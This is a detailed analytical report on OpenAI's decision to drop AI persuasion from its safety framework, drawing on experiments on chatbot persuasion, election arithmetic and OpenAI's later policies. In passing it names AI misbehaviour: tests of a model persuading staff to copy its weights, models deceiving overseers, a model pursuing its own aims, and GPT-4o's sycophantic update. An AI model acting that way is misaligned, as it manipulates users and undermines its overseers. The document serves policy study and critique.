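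OpenAI says its Research Categories are for two sorts of capability, including those that need more research "before they can be rigorously measured." The unnamed researcher's argument that persuasion is hard to test is therefore a good reason to remove it from the Tracked Categories, and an equally good reason to add it to the Research Categories. This weakens the argument as a defense of OpenAI's decision.

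The other sort is a capability that causes no direct harm but could undermine the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. Persuasion fits this too. The tests OpenAI sketched in 2023 included one of whether a model could talk employees into copying its weights (the files that contain the trained model) to a new location, and another of whether a biology laboratory would approve subtly dangerous research proposals written by a model. A model that passed either test would make OpenAI's security and biology safeguards less reliable, whether or not it could influence an election.

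OpenAI promised to continue studying "persuasive and relational capabilities." It mentioned two areas, emotional well-being and preventing bias in its products, and neither is a measure of how far a model can change people's minds. The promise also does not include the periodic review that a Research Category would have brought. Persuasion could still return to the framework, which OpenAI reviews at least once a year, but nobody at the company is specifically responsible for bringing it back to the Safety Advisory Group.

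Mowshowitz argued that needing more research to quantify a risk does not make the risk go away, and that OpenAI should at least define High and Critical thresholds for its Research Categories, even if it had to judge them qualitatively. He also asked o3, OpenAI's own model, to assess the company's reasoning on persuasion. It rated the reasoning "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's answer depends too much on how the question is asked to be good evidence, but the recommendation is sensible.

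The beta category also included tests of deception and social engineering, and OpenAI split up what remained of them. Social engineering now appears only in a parenthesis under Long-range Autonomy, the Research Category for models that can carry out a long attack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed." A model that phoned a help desk and got a password reset while breaking into a company's network on its own would count, but the same call would not count there if a criminal were directing the model. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests might catch the criminal's call as part of a larger attack, but a simple fraud against a pensioner would fall outside the framework.

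Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI and the founder of TrueMedia, which provides tools against AI-manipulated content, told Fortune that "downgrading deception" was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. His description is partly right. OpenAI still lists deception of the people and systems overseeing a model under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards, but it dropped any test of how well a model deceives everyone else. Growing persuasive power is a reason to measure the ability, but it is weaker evidence about whether the harm would be severe.

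Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made a similar distinction but supported the decision. In a footnote to his review, he wrote that dropping persuasion "seems right to me." He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, and less worried about models changing people's views, which he thought OpenAI had focused on. His agreement carries some weight because he is a critic of the company. In the same post, he called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and described the revised framework as clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate," especially for the risk that models act against their developers' wishes.

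His distinction roughly matches the tests OpenAI had been running. The opinion studies and Reddit comparisons were about changing views, while the two games between models were about manipulation. OpenAI could have stopped the first group of tests and kept the games under a Research Category for manipulation, with a stated response such as closer monitoring or release to vetted customers first. That would have addressed most of his concern and much of Etzioni's with little extra effort.

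### Nuclear risk in the same revision

OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risk on the same page, so its two explanations can be compared. The nuclear paragraph, at about 170 words, is only a little longer than the persuasion paragraph, but more of it is about the risk itself.

OpenAI said that the basics of weapon design are public, but building a working weapon takes extensive classified expertise, fissile material and specialized equipment. It argued that these legal and practical controls prevent anyone from fully studying nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI did not name the criterion that nuclear risk fails either, but its argument implies that the risk is not measurable, because a company without access to classified information cannot build a good test.

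| | Nuclear and radiological | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| New status | Research Category | None in the framework |
| Reason specific to the risk | Classified knowledge and physical barriers | Many of the challenges need society-wide solutions |
| Research promised | Threat models, better tests and a priority for nuclear over radiological risk | Continued study, with no stated output |
| Check on existing safeguards | OpenAI tests whether models refuse weapons questions | "Safeguards" behind the political rule, with no test described |
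| Response if the ability grows | Heighten safeguards, in consultation with the US government | None stated |

The nuclear response is vague, since OpenAI did not define how capable a model must be to trigger it. But if a model turned out to give weapons builders real help, outsiders could ask about the response, and OpenAI would have to explain what it had heightened and whom it had consulted. OpenAI made no comparable promise about an extraordinarily persuasive model.

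Mowshowitz's reaction suggests that critics did not oppose demotion in principle. He was content with the nuclear decision, writing that "prioritization is important" and that the subject was still getting its proper share of attention, although he was surprised that OpenAI and the government had not yet solved classified testing. He strongly disliked the move of autonomous replication to a Research Category, and said he was "definitely not okay with" the persuasion decision. He had counted the persuasion category among the best things in the first version because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

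### The timing

Several critics focused more on the timing than on OpenAI's reasons. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the publication of the framework but told Fortune it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were approaching them. Axios noted that OpenAI's recent models had already risen to Medium on persuasion, one level below the rating that would block a release. The revision also came out just before o3, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that OpenAI's leadership would not keep to the framework if it got in their way.

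Etzioni wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues." The documents cannot settle OpenAI's motive, but they give some reason to doubt that it simply dropped whatever was about to become burdensome. In the same revision, OpenAI wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it kept the biology and cybersecurity categories, where it expected to need serious safeguards. The cybersecurity category delayed Astra sixteen months later, while persuasion had never delayed anything. However, removing biological weapons from the framework would have caused a far bigger outcry than removing persuasion.

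Even if OpenAI had kept persuasion as a category, outsiders would have learned less about it than before, because Version 2 abolished the Low and Medium levels for every category. OpenAI said these levels "were not operationally involved" in the work. That is hard to reconcile with the o3-mini system card, in which OpenAI had tied its heightened monitoring to the Medium rating for persuasion.

The revision had defenders, and even critics gave OpenAI credit for publishing it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because the new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose), but he also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete. For instance, it omits the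 removal of "unknown unknowns," OpenAI's earlier commitment to keep looking for catastrophic risks not on its list. That commitment might have allowed persuasion to return to the framework, though Stein-Perlman was glad OpenAI removed it, because he thought it had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

OpenAI recorded its decision to move persuasion out of its framework and gave a reason, which is more than some developers do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI against 65 criteria and found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argued that outsiders need both a change log and the reasons behind each change to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening. OpenAI's reason is too general for outsiders to check, because OpenAI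 claimed that persuasion fails "the criteria" without specifying which one.

OpenAI has a chance to be more precise, because in August 2026 it promised to revise its April 2025 framework. It was still applying that framework in September, in its *Path to Astra* announcement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the monitoring, alignment and security of models during training and deployment, but does not mention persuasion among them.

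## Whether AI persuasion meets OpenAI's criteria

Failing any one of OpenAI's criteria is enough to keep a risk out of its Tracked Categories. Persuasion fails the severity criterion, mainly because of how OpenAI counts harm. Independent experiments show fairly clearly that AI persuasion is net new, at least in written conversation. The evidence on the other three criteria is unsettled.

### Measurable

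Researchers measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion, having some of them talk to a model that argues for one side, and then asking again. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The conversations averaged nine minutes and moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written. OpenAI's Reddit tests, which used single replies, may therefore have understated how persuasive a chatbot can be.

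Views of presidential candidates moved less. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), three rounds of messages raised support for the favored candidate by two to three points out of 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate, and it reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

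Tailoring the argument to the listener mattered less than many people had feared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 had its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other details, the odds that the opponent would move toward its side were 81.2 percent higher than in debates between two people. The researchers first reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with these details than without them. Their *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error (the corrected P value is 0.07). In the much larger UK study, personalization added only about 0.4 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive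 than a generic one.

Facts, or statements that sounded like facts, made a bigger difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to argue with facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. They also trained a second model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would be the most convincing, and choosing replies this way made a small open model as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model's size mattered less than its later training. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart differed by 3.5 points. A developer therefore cannot tell from a model's size how persuasive it is, and may need to test it again after each update.

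The gains in persuasion came with a drop in accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, against 78 percent with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30 percent of its claims wrong, nearly twice the average rate. The errors seem to come from making so many claims, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand of MIT, who worked on both the UK study and the *Nature* one, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

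OpenAI's criterion calls for tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and opinion change may be a poor guide even to what people do next. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the models and prompts that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures (the correlation in the first experiment was 0.05). Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

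Scores from third-party raters, which OpenAI had relied on for o1, are an even poorer guide. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that these scores rarely match how many people's minds a message changes. Better tests need not take long, since Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people for their first experiment in six days. Whether persuasion meets this criterion remains unsettled, because researchers can measure the ability well but nobody has shown that any score tracks harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind.

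### Net new

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI offers persuasion nobody could have bought in 2021, at least at the same price. It reports four experiments that compared AI models with people of increasing skill and preparation. In total, 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations, each with a model or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions.

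| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion by humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight paid hours of research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
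| 43 of the same debaters, coached | Eight more hours, using a tool built around the AI that beat them | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The researchers paid bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues. No debater beat the AI by a statistically significant margin. The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

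The advantage extended to small donations. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the AI raised giving by about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

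Chen and colleagues had earlier found no such advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as a three-minute video of a teacher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than campaign ads. These were older models, and the researchers had told them to build rapport rather than present many facts, which may account for much of the difference. Videos are also a harder comparison for AI than human conversation, because one video can reach millions.

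The cost figures still support OpenAI's critics. Chen and colleagues spent about five cents on computing per conversation. The canvassers in the later study earned £140 an hour, or more than £20 for a ten-minute conversation, though that pay was deliberately generous. Persuasion in written conversation therefore meets this criterion, because an organization can now buy a service that persuades better than experts for a tiny fraction of what experts cost. It is less clear that AI makes mass political persuasion new, since a campaign in 2021 could already buy advertising that reached tens of millions of people.

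### Instantaneous or irremediable

Opinions changed by a chatbot mostly drift back, which counts against calling the harm irremediable.

| Experiment | Outcome | Time since conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, as reported by Vargiu and Nai | Support for a presidential candidate | One month | About a third of the shift |
| Chen and colleagues, first experiment | Support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | About 5 of 13 points |
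| Hackenburg and colleagues, UK study | Views on policy, after talking to GPT-4o | One month | 36 to 42 percent of the shift |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | Views on policy | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert study | A new choice about donating | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

The human persuaders' effect had disappeared by the last follow-up on policy views, so AI persuasion lasted at least as long. But the AI's effect shrank by about six-sevenths within a year, which suggests that much of the damage fades with time. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow, which matters because many people use the same chatbot every day.

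People's actions still have effects after the opinions behind them fade. A petition signature stays on the petition, and a vote counts even if the voter regrets it a month later. A campaign that knows its effects fade can wait until the last week before the election. Voters can still remove a government at the next election, which is a remedy of sorts, though a slow one. Persuasion's effects on opinions do not meet the criterion, but its effects on votes arguably do, so whether persuasion as a whole meets it is unsettled.

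### Plausible

The most familiar way persuasion could lead to severe harm is a model changing the result of an election. Someone would first have to get voters to talk to the chatbot, whereas the experimenters paid participants to do so. Participants in the *Nature* experiment also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, people can close the window or hear the other side.

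Chen and colleagues looked beyond survey panels for an audience by buying ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version offered them a dollar. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The researchers estimated that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They estimated a cost of $48 to $74 per vote, compared with $100 for conventional video ads. They concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

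Suppose five million people vote in a hypothetical state election and one candidate leads by half a percentage point, or 25,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the leader to the opponent narrows the lead by two votes, so 12,500 switches would produce a tie. Suppose also that a conversation persuades three voters in every hundred to switch. This is generous, because three is the top of the two-to-three-point range in the *Nature* study, which measured support on a scale, and support can rise without changing anyone's vote. If the conversation takes place a month before the election and a third of the effect survives, one voter in a hundred is still persuaded on election day.

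If half the electorate saw an ad that worked as well as Chen and colleagues' paid offer, about 22,000 people would talk to the chatbot. Around 220 would switch, less than 2 percent of the number needed to produce a tie. Reaching that number would require a quarter of the electorate to talk to the chatbot.

The result is very sensitive to timing and to how well laboratory effects carry over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect in their experiments would remain for ads people had to watch on YouTube, and the median answer was 14 percent. This estimate is a useful pessimistic case, although Chen and colleagues did not apply it to chatbots, and people who choose to chat may pay closer attention than people waiting for a video.

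| Timing and assumed real-world effect | Switches per 100 conversations | Share of the electorate that must talk to the model for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Eve of the election, full effect | 3 | 8 percent |
| One month before, full effect | 1 | 25 percent |
| Eve of the election, 14 percent of the effect | 0.42 | 60 percent |
| One month before, 14 percent of the effect | 0.14 | Impossible, even if everyone did |

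A rival campaign with an equally good chatbot could cancel much of the effect. In the petition study, the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed, so a campaign might do better by getting its own supporters to vote, though no experiment described here measured turnout.

An outside group that has to recruit its own audience is therefore unlikely to swing even a close election with an AI chatbot. A company whose chatbot voters already use could reach 8 or 25 percent of them much more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the expert study that suppliers could tip political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Someone who gained control of a popular chatbot, or a model pursuing aims of its own, would have the same reach. The pathway is plausible in those cases but has not been shown for ordinary misuse. It counts under OpenAI's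 criterion only if a changed election is a severe harm.

### Severe

Suppose a chatbot had swung the hypothetical election above. Voters would have a government that most of them would not otherwise have chosen, but there would be no harm on election day under OpenAI's definition. The harm would become severe only if the new government's decisions killed thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI were willing to trace those decisions back to the chatbot. The definition therefore excludes direct harm to elections, however many are affected.

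The definition also excludes harm to a person's ability to make up their own mind. In the expert study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' sense that they had learned a lot. Someone who changes her mind after hearing false claims she didn't detect has been wronged, even if she never loses any money.

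Fraud is different because its losses are in money. On a stricter reading, "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, which would mean 20 million victims losing $10,000 each. OpenAI does not say whether the damage must come from a single incident or can be the total from many small frauds over several years. Ordinary scams could reach the threshold only if their losses are added together, and even then it would be very high.

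OpenAI already accepts a similar argument about hacking, where it worries that models will remove bottlenecks for criminals. Hackenburg and colleagues note that scams are similarly limited by the number of people available to run them. But a model that persuades people to give part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity may be much less effective at getting strangers to hand over their savings. There is no good estimate of how much fraud AI persuasion would add. AI persuasion does not meet OpenAI's definition of severity for elections, and nobody has shown that it does for fraud.

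### The best case for and against exclusion

The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that its rules require a risk to meet all five criteria, and persuasion fails one. Most of the measured effects of AI persuasion also fade. Conditions on releasing OpenAI's models would do little to stop a determined propagandist, who could train a small open model to be nearly as persuasive as some commercial ones. Reaching people is harder than persuading them, and investigators who look for networks of fake accounts target that harder task.

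However, persuasion fails the severity criterion because of the units OpenAI chose for measuring harm, and the experiments cannot show whether those were the right ones. In 2023 OpenAI believed a model could "dramatically affect elections", and it could have added a measure for that harm instead of dropping the category. Models have also quickly become more persuasive. OpenAI's studies in 2024 did not find GPT-4o more persuasive than people overall, but within two years other researchers found that newer models could beat champion debaters in text. OpenAI says it reviews its Tracked Categories when it learns "significant new information", and these findings seem to qualify.

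The case for excluding persuasion is stronger when the danger is a customer misusing a model than when it is a chatbot that millions of people already consult, because the customer still needs to find an audience.

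## What the other policies did about persuasion after the move

After removing persuasion from its framework, OpenAI made its Model Spec rule on political manipulation harder to override, narrowed the definition in its campaigning ban, and added safeguards for elections. By late 2026, none of these published rules included a test of persuasive ability or a condition for releasing a model.

### The political rule in the Model Spec

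OpenAI wrote its rule against political manipulation before it moved persuasion out of its safety framework. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz listed the rule among the fixed rules in the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which dates from when OpenAI was still rating its models for persuasion. In the April 11, 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to produce anything "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups."

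Under this rule, whether a model should help depends on the audience. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that stir up young British people by dwelling on their money worries. It may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if the speech is for a general audience. OpenAI also considered a 41-year-old father who asks the model to persuade him to change his vote. The model should give him general arguments for the other candidate without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the target.

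This rule is a weak limit on persuasion. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tailoring the argument to the listener mattered much less than arguing from facts. A model that follows the rule can still give every user a confident case for one candidate, full of facts. OpenAI still has good reason to stop a model from exploiting a neighbor's insecurities, since that wrongs him whether or not it works.

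In September 2025 OpenAI reorganized the Spec's levels of authority, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The political rule had been at "platform" level, which had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages (instructions that accompany a conversation and are usually hidden from users). OpenAI renamed that level "root" and put it above system messages. No instruction from OpenAI, a business customer or a user is now supposed to switch the rule off in a conversation.

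OpenAI also reworded the sentence on what the rule allows. In April it permitted "general persuasive political content," including content for or against a particular politician. By the October 27, 2025 edition, it permitted content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any political topic, which is nearly the same. The sample answers changed more. The approved reply to the request about the neighbor was a one-line refusal in April, but in October the model declines and then offers to draft a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him. This is more helpful to someone with an honest reason to write, but it also gives someone who wants to manipulate the neighbor most of a letter.

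Public feedback may explain some of the rewording. In a 2025 exercise, OpenAI found that people agreed about 80 percent of the time with a model that ranked answers according to the Spec. Disagreements clustered around the limits of acceptable speech, including political content. OpenAI's summary of the Spec's August 2026 edition mentions guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, and some small edits, but no change to the political rule.

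The October 2025 pledge against "targeted or scaled" manipulation is broader than the rule because it covers scale and isn't limited to politics. OpenAI applied it to all deployments of its models. According to its 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise addresses the danger that the experiments make most plausible, a company biasing a chatbot that voters already use. OpenAI's old persuasion tests didn't address that danger, because they measured how well a model could persuade when told to.

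Users have to take the promise largely on trust, although anyone can check how ChatGPT answers political questions. The promise also does not bind businesses that build on OpenAI's models. They can explicitly override the default of objectivity, so a business may build a chatbot that argues for one side as long as it follows the political rule and the usage policies.

There is little evidence on how well the models follow the political rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published. For each of 46 statements in OpenAI's Spec, the researchers had a model write test requests, kept 20 of them and asked models to judge the replies. GPT-4.1 averaged 74 or 79 percent (the paper gives both figures) and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The researchers picked requests likely to produce a mix of good and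 bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

Newer models do better on OpenAI's own tests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, reported overall compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 80 percent for o3 and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their 596 prompts cover 225 clauses, or fewer than three per clause, and they published scores for whole sections of the Spec, so the political rule has no score of its own. They limited the prompts to simple, everyday requests and have not yet added adversarial ones, so the tests leave out the people a rule against manipulation is mainly aimed at.

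### From campaigning to scaled messaging

OpenAI cited its ban on political campaigning and lobbying as one reason it could remove persuasion from the framework. It has since defined the ban more clearly and narrowly.

| Date | Where OpenAI described the ban | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and October 27, 2025 | Model Spec | Campaigning or lobbying, "including the generation of political messaging at scale" |
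| October 29, 2025 | Usage policies | "Political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" |
| 2026 | Help article | Campaigning means "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure |
| November 20, 2026 | Usage policies | The same words as in October 2025 |

The October 2025 revision probably did not change the political ban. OpenAI replaced the separate guidance it had given for its different services since January 2024 with one list for all its products. The list prohibits using OpenAI's services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and gives campaigning as an example without defining it. Two days before the revision, OpenAI had repeated the older description of the ban in the new edition of the Model Spec, which suggests that it saw no difference.

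The list also includes scams, which OpenAI had not mentioned when it explained the persuasion decision. In both 2025 editions of the Spec, OpenAI says that spamming and scamming are hard to prevent through model behavior because they depend on what people do with the text afterward, so it relies mainly on enforcement against fraud. Models should still refuse when a user reveals an illegal purpose.

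*Political Campaigning Restrictions*, OpenAI's 2026 help article, gave the definition. Campaigns may use OpenAI's tools to summarize polls, analyze data, brainstorm slogans and draft speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use the tools to produce messages at scale, decide which voters should get which message, run chatbots that talk to the public or send messages automatically. The restrictions apply to every user, whether or not they work for a campaign.

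On paper this narrows the ban, because scaled messaging used to be one example of prohibited campaigning and is now the definition of it. The practical change is probably smaller, because the Model Spec had let models write a persuasive speech for a candidate since at least April 2025. A campaign that asked for one, however, seemed to be breaking the usage policies. OpenAI resolved that contradiction by allowing campaigns to make such requests.

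The article is otherwise strict. It covers implied as well as direct advocacy, and it prohibits messages written for particular groups of voters even if a person checks each one before it goes out. OpenAI also prohibited fake endorsements, fake letters from voters and deceptive synthetic media. A campaign could not have inferred most of these rules from the phrase "political campaigning" in the usage policies.

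But OpenAI does not say how much messaging counts as "scaled." A volunteer is allowed to ask ChatGPT for a two-minute speech supporting a school board candidate. If she asks for the same text as a campaign email, she may be breaking the rules, because the article lists campaign emails among the things users may not create. If she pastes the speech into an email herself, OpenAI has no way of knowing.

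The definition's omission of issue advocacy is a larger gap. It covers candidates, parties and ballot measures, but most of the experiments described earlier measured opinions about policy. An organization that used OpenAI's models to change people's minds about immigration, with no ballot measure pending, would not be campaigning under this definition. OpenAI might still treat the work as lobbying, which the article does not define, or as manipulation. An open argument based on true facts would be hard to call manipulation, though it may be the most effective approach.

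OpenAI seems to regard at least some of these limits as temporary, since it says in the article that they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI." Its usage policies let it grant exceptions to partners, for example for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work. It does not rule out exceptions to the bans on manipulation and campaigning, and it does not promise to publish the exceptions it grants.

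### The 2026 elections and misuse investigations

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how the company applied these rules in a year of major elections, including the US midterms. OpenAI barred political advertisers from its platform "this cycle" and repeated the ban on scaled campaign messaging. It also arranged for ChatGPT to show official voting information and live vote counts from The Associated Press.

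Many of the other measures were about whether content is authentic. OpenAI added an invisible watermark to the images its tools generate and previewed a public site where people can check for it. By October 2026, if someone asked for a picture of election interference, its tools would return a cartoon instead of a realistic image. These measures, like the content labels OpenAI cited in 2025, help against fakes but don't help when a conversation changes someone's vote.

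In the fall of 2025, OpenAI also announced a test for political bias, which checks whether ChatGPT stays objective on political topics. The company says it designs its models not to hide relevant facts or nudge users in a particular direction. The test is useful because ChatGPT has a very large audience, and the persuasion category never required it. Like the Model Spec tests, it measures conduct rather than persuasive ability.

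OpenAI says its misuse investigators look for covert influence operations, attempts to discourage voting, and deception about where AI-generated content came from. It has published reports on what they find since February 2024. On the election page, it says its detection has improved since 2024, but it doesn't say how many operations it stopped or accounts it closed, or estimate how many people saw the content.

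Even with those figures, outsiders would learn little about how persuasive the models are. OpenAI's reports cover only the influence operations it caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. If few people saw the posts, that may only mean that the operators were bad at finding an audience, which Chen, Kalla and colleagues also found to be the hard part. If many people saw them, investigators still could not tell how many changed their minds without an experiment that included a comparison group.

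The investigations can also uncover tactics that OpenAI's tests missed, as they did with repeated exposure and emotional reliance. OpenAI can still use such discoveries to design a better test and apply it to the next model, as it could have under the old framework, but no rule now requires it to.

### A model that flattered its users

In April 2025, the month of the persuasion decision, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update. Ahmed and colleagues recount that OpenAI blamed training changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company acknowledged that the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy.

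Flattery differs from the persuasion that OpenAI used to measure, because a flatterer confirms beliefs instead of changing them. But it is still a form of influence and falls within the "persuasive and relational capabilities" that OpenAI had just promised to study. The case is also a fair test of how well a behavior rule works at release, because OpenAI had a rule against flattery but trained the model in a way that undermined it, and its pre-release checks did not stop the update.

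Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have helped. None of OpenAI's published persuasion tests measured flattery, and a model could be very good at persuading another model to give it money without praising anyone. Removing the category did not cause this failure, but the failure is a reason to doubt OpenAI's assurance that its other policies could handle persuasion risks.

OpenAI then disclosed more about how it tests model behavior before and after release. In October 2025 it also added a root-level section to the Model Spec, "Respect real-world ties," which discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the model. By March 2026 it listed sycophancy among the subjects of its more targeted tests.

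Guo and Wolfe wrote prompts for every policy section of the Spec that concerns text, so their tests should cover the new section. Each prompt is a short conversation, and Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer ones. But emotional reliance builds up over weeks, so for now these tests have the same limitation as OpenAI's old persuasion tests.

The withdrawal of the GPT-4o update also shows that OpenAI can reverse a change after release. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. This supports its argument that monitoring can handle harms that people can repair. A company has less need to get every release right if it can restore the previous model in a day or two.

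Quick rollbacks depend on someone noticing the problem. Users could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and the o4-mini update set off automatic flags. Users have nothing to complain about when a model is somewhat more persuasive than the last one, and its answers may all comply with the rules. Hackenburg and colleagues needed a large experiment to find that one version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than another.

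### Models that people download

Usage policies and investigations depend on people using OpenAI's own services. On August 5, 2025, less than four months after the move, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download. It designed them for teams that want to run and customize models on their own computers or through hosting companies.

Suppose a group downloads one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write posts for a network of fake accounts before a local election. OpenAI receives no requests, so its investigators cannot see that someone has asked for a thousand similar posts, and they have no account to close. If the group uses a hosting company, that company might notice, but that would depend on its rules and diligence. OpenAI could still learn of the operation from a social media company or a journalist, but it could not cut off the group's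 access to the model.

The Model Spec has slightly more effect. If OpenAI has trained a model to refuse certain requests, downloaded copies will refuse them too. But a group that can customize a model can also train it to stop refusing. It could also make the model more persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with a small open model. For these two models, OpenAI therefore cannot enforce its later pledge not to allow its models to be used for scaled manipulation.

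OpenAI loses control of an open-weight model once it releases it, so testing before release matters much more for gpt-oss than for ChatGPT, where the company can correct its mistakes. The beta framework would presumably have required OpenAI to rate the gpt-oss models for persuasion before release, but version 2 did not, and neither do any of the policies that now cover the risk.

The practical loss may have been small. OpenAI had never published a persuasion rating above Medium, and a Medium rating would have allowed the release. Other developers also publish open models, so a group that could not get this one could have used another. The gap will matter more if OpenAI releases the weights of a much more persuasive model, because it could not withdraw the model or see what people did with it.

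### What remains of the five functions

The table compares how the beta framework and the policies in force in late 2026 treat persuasion, using the five functions from the start of this report.

| Function | Beta framework | Late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring ability before release | Persuasion tests and a rating | Tests of rule-following and political bias | Lost as a duty; the new tests measure conduct |
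| Release condition | No release above Medium after safeguards | None for persuasion; OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model afterward | Lost |
| Named decision-maker | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Staff from many departments approve the Model Spec; investigators act on accounts | Lost for the question of whether a model is too persuasive |
| Public report | A rating and test scores, published by choice | Compliance scores by section; reports on selected misuse | Replaced with different information |
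| Procedure for changing the rule | A written case to the advisory group, not necessarily public | Public editions of the Spec; a changelog for usage policies; a help article without one | Replaced; more open for the Spec, less so for the campaigning ban |

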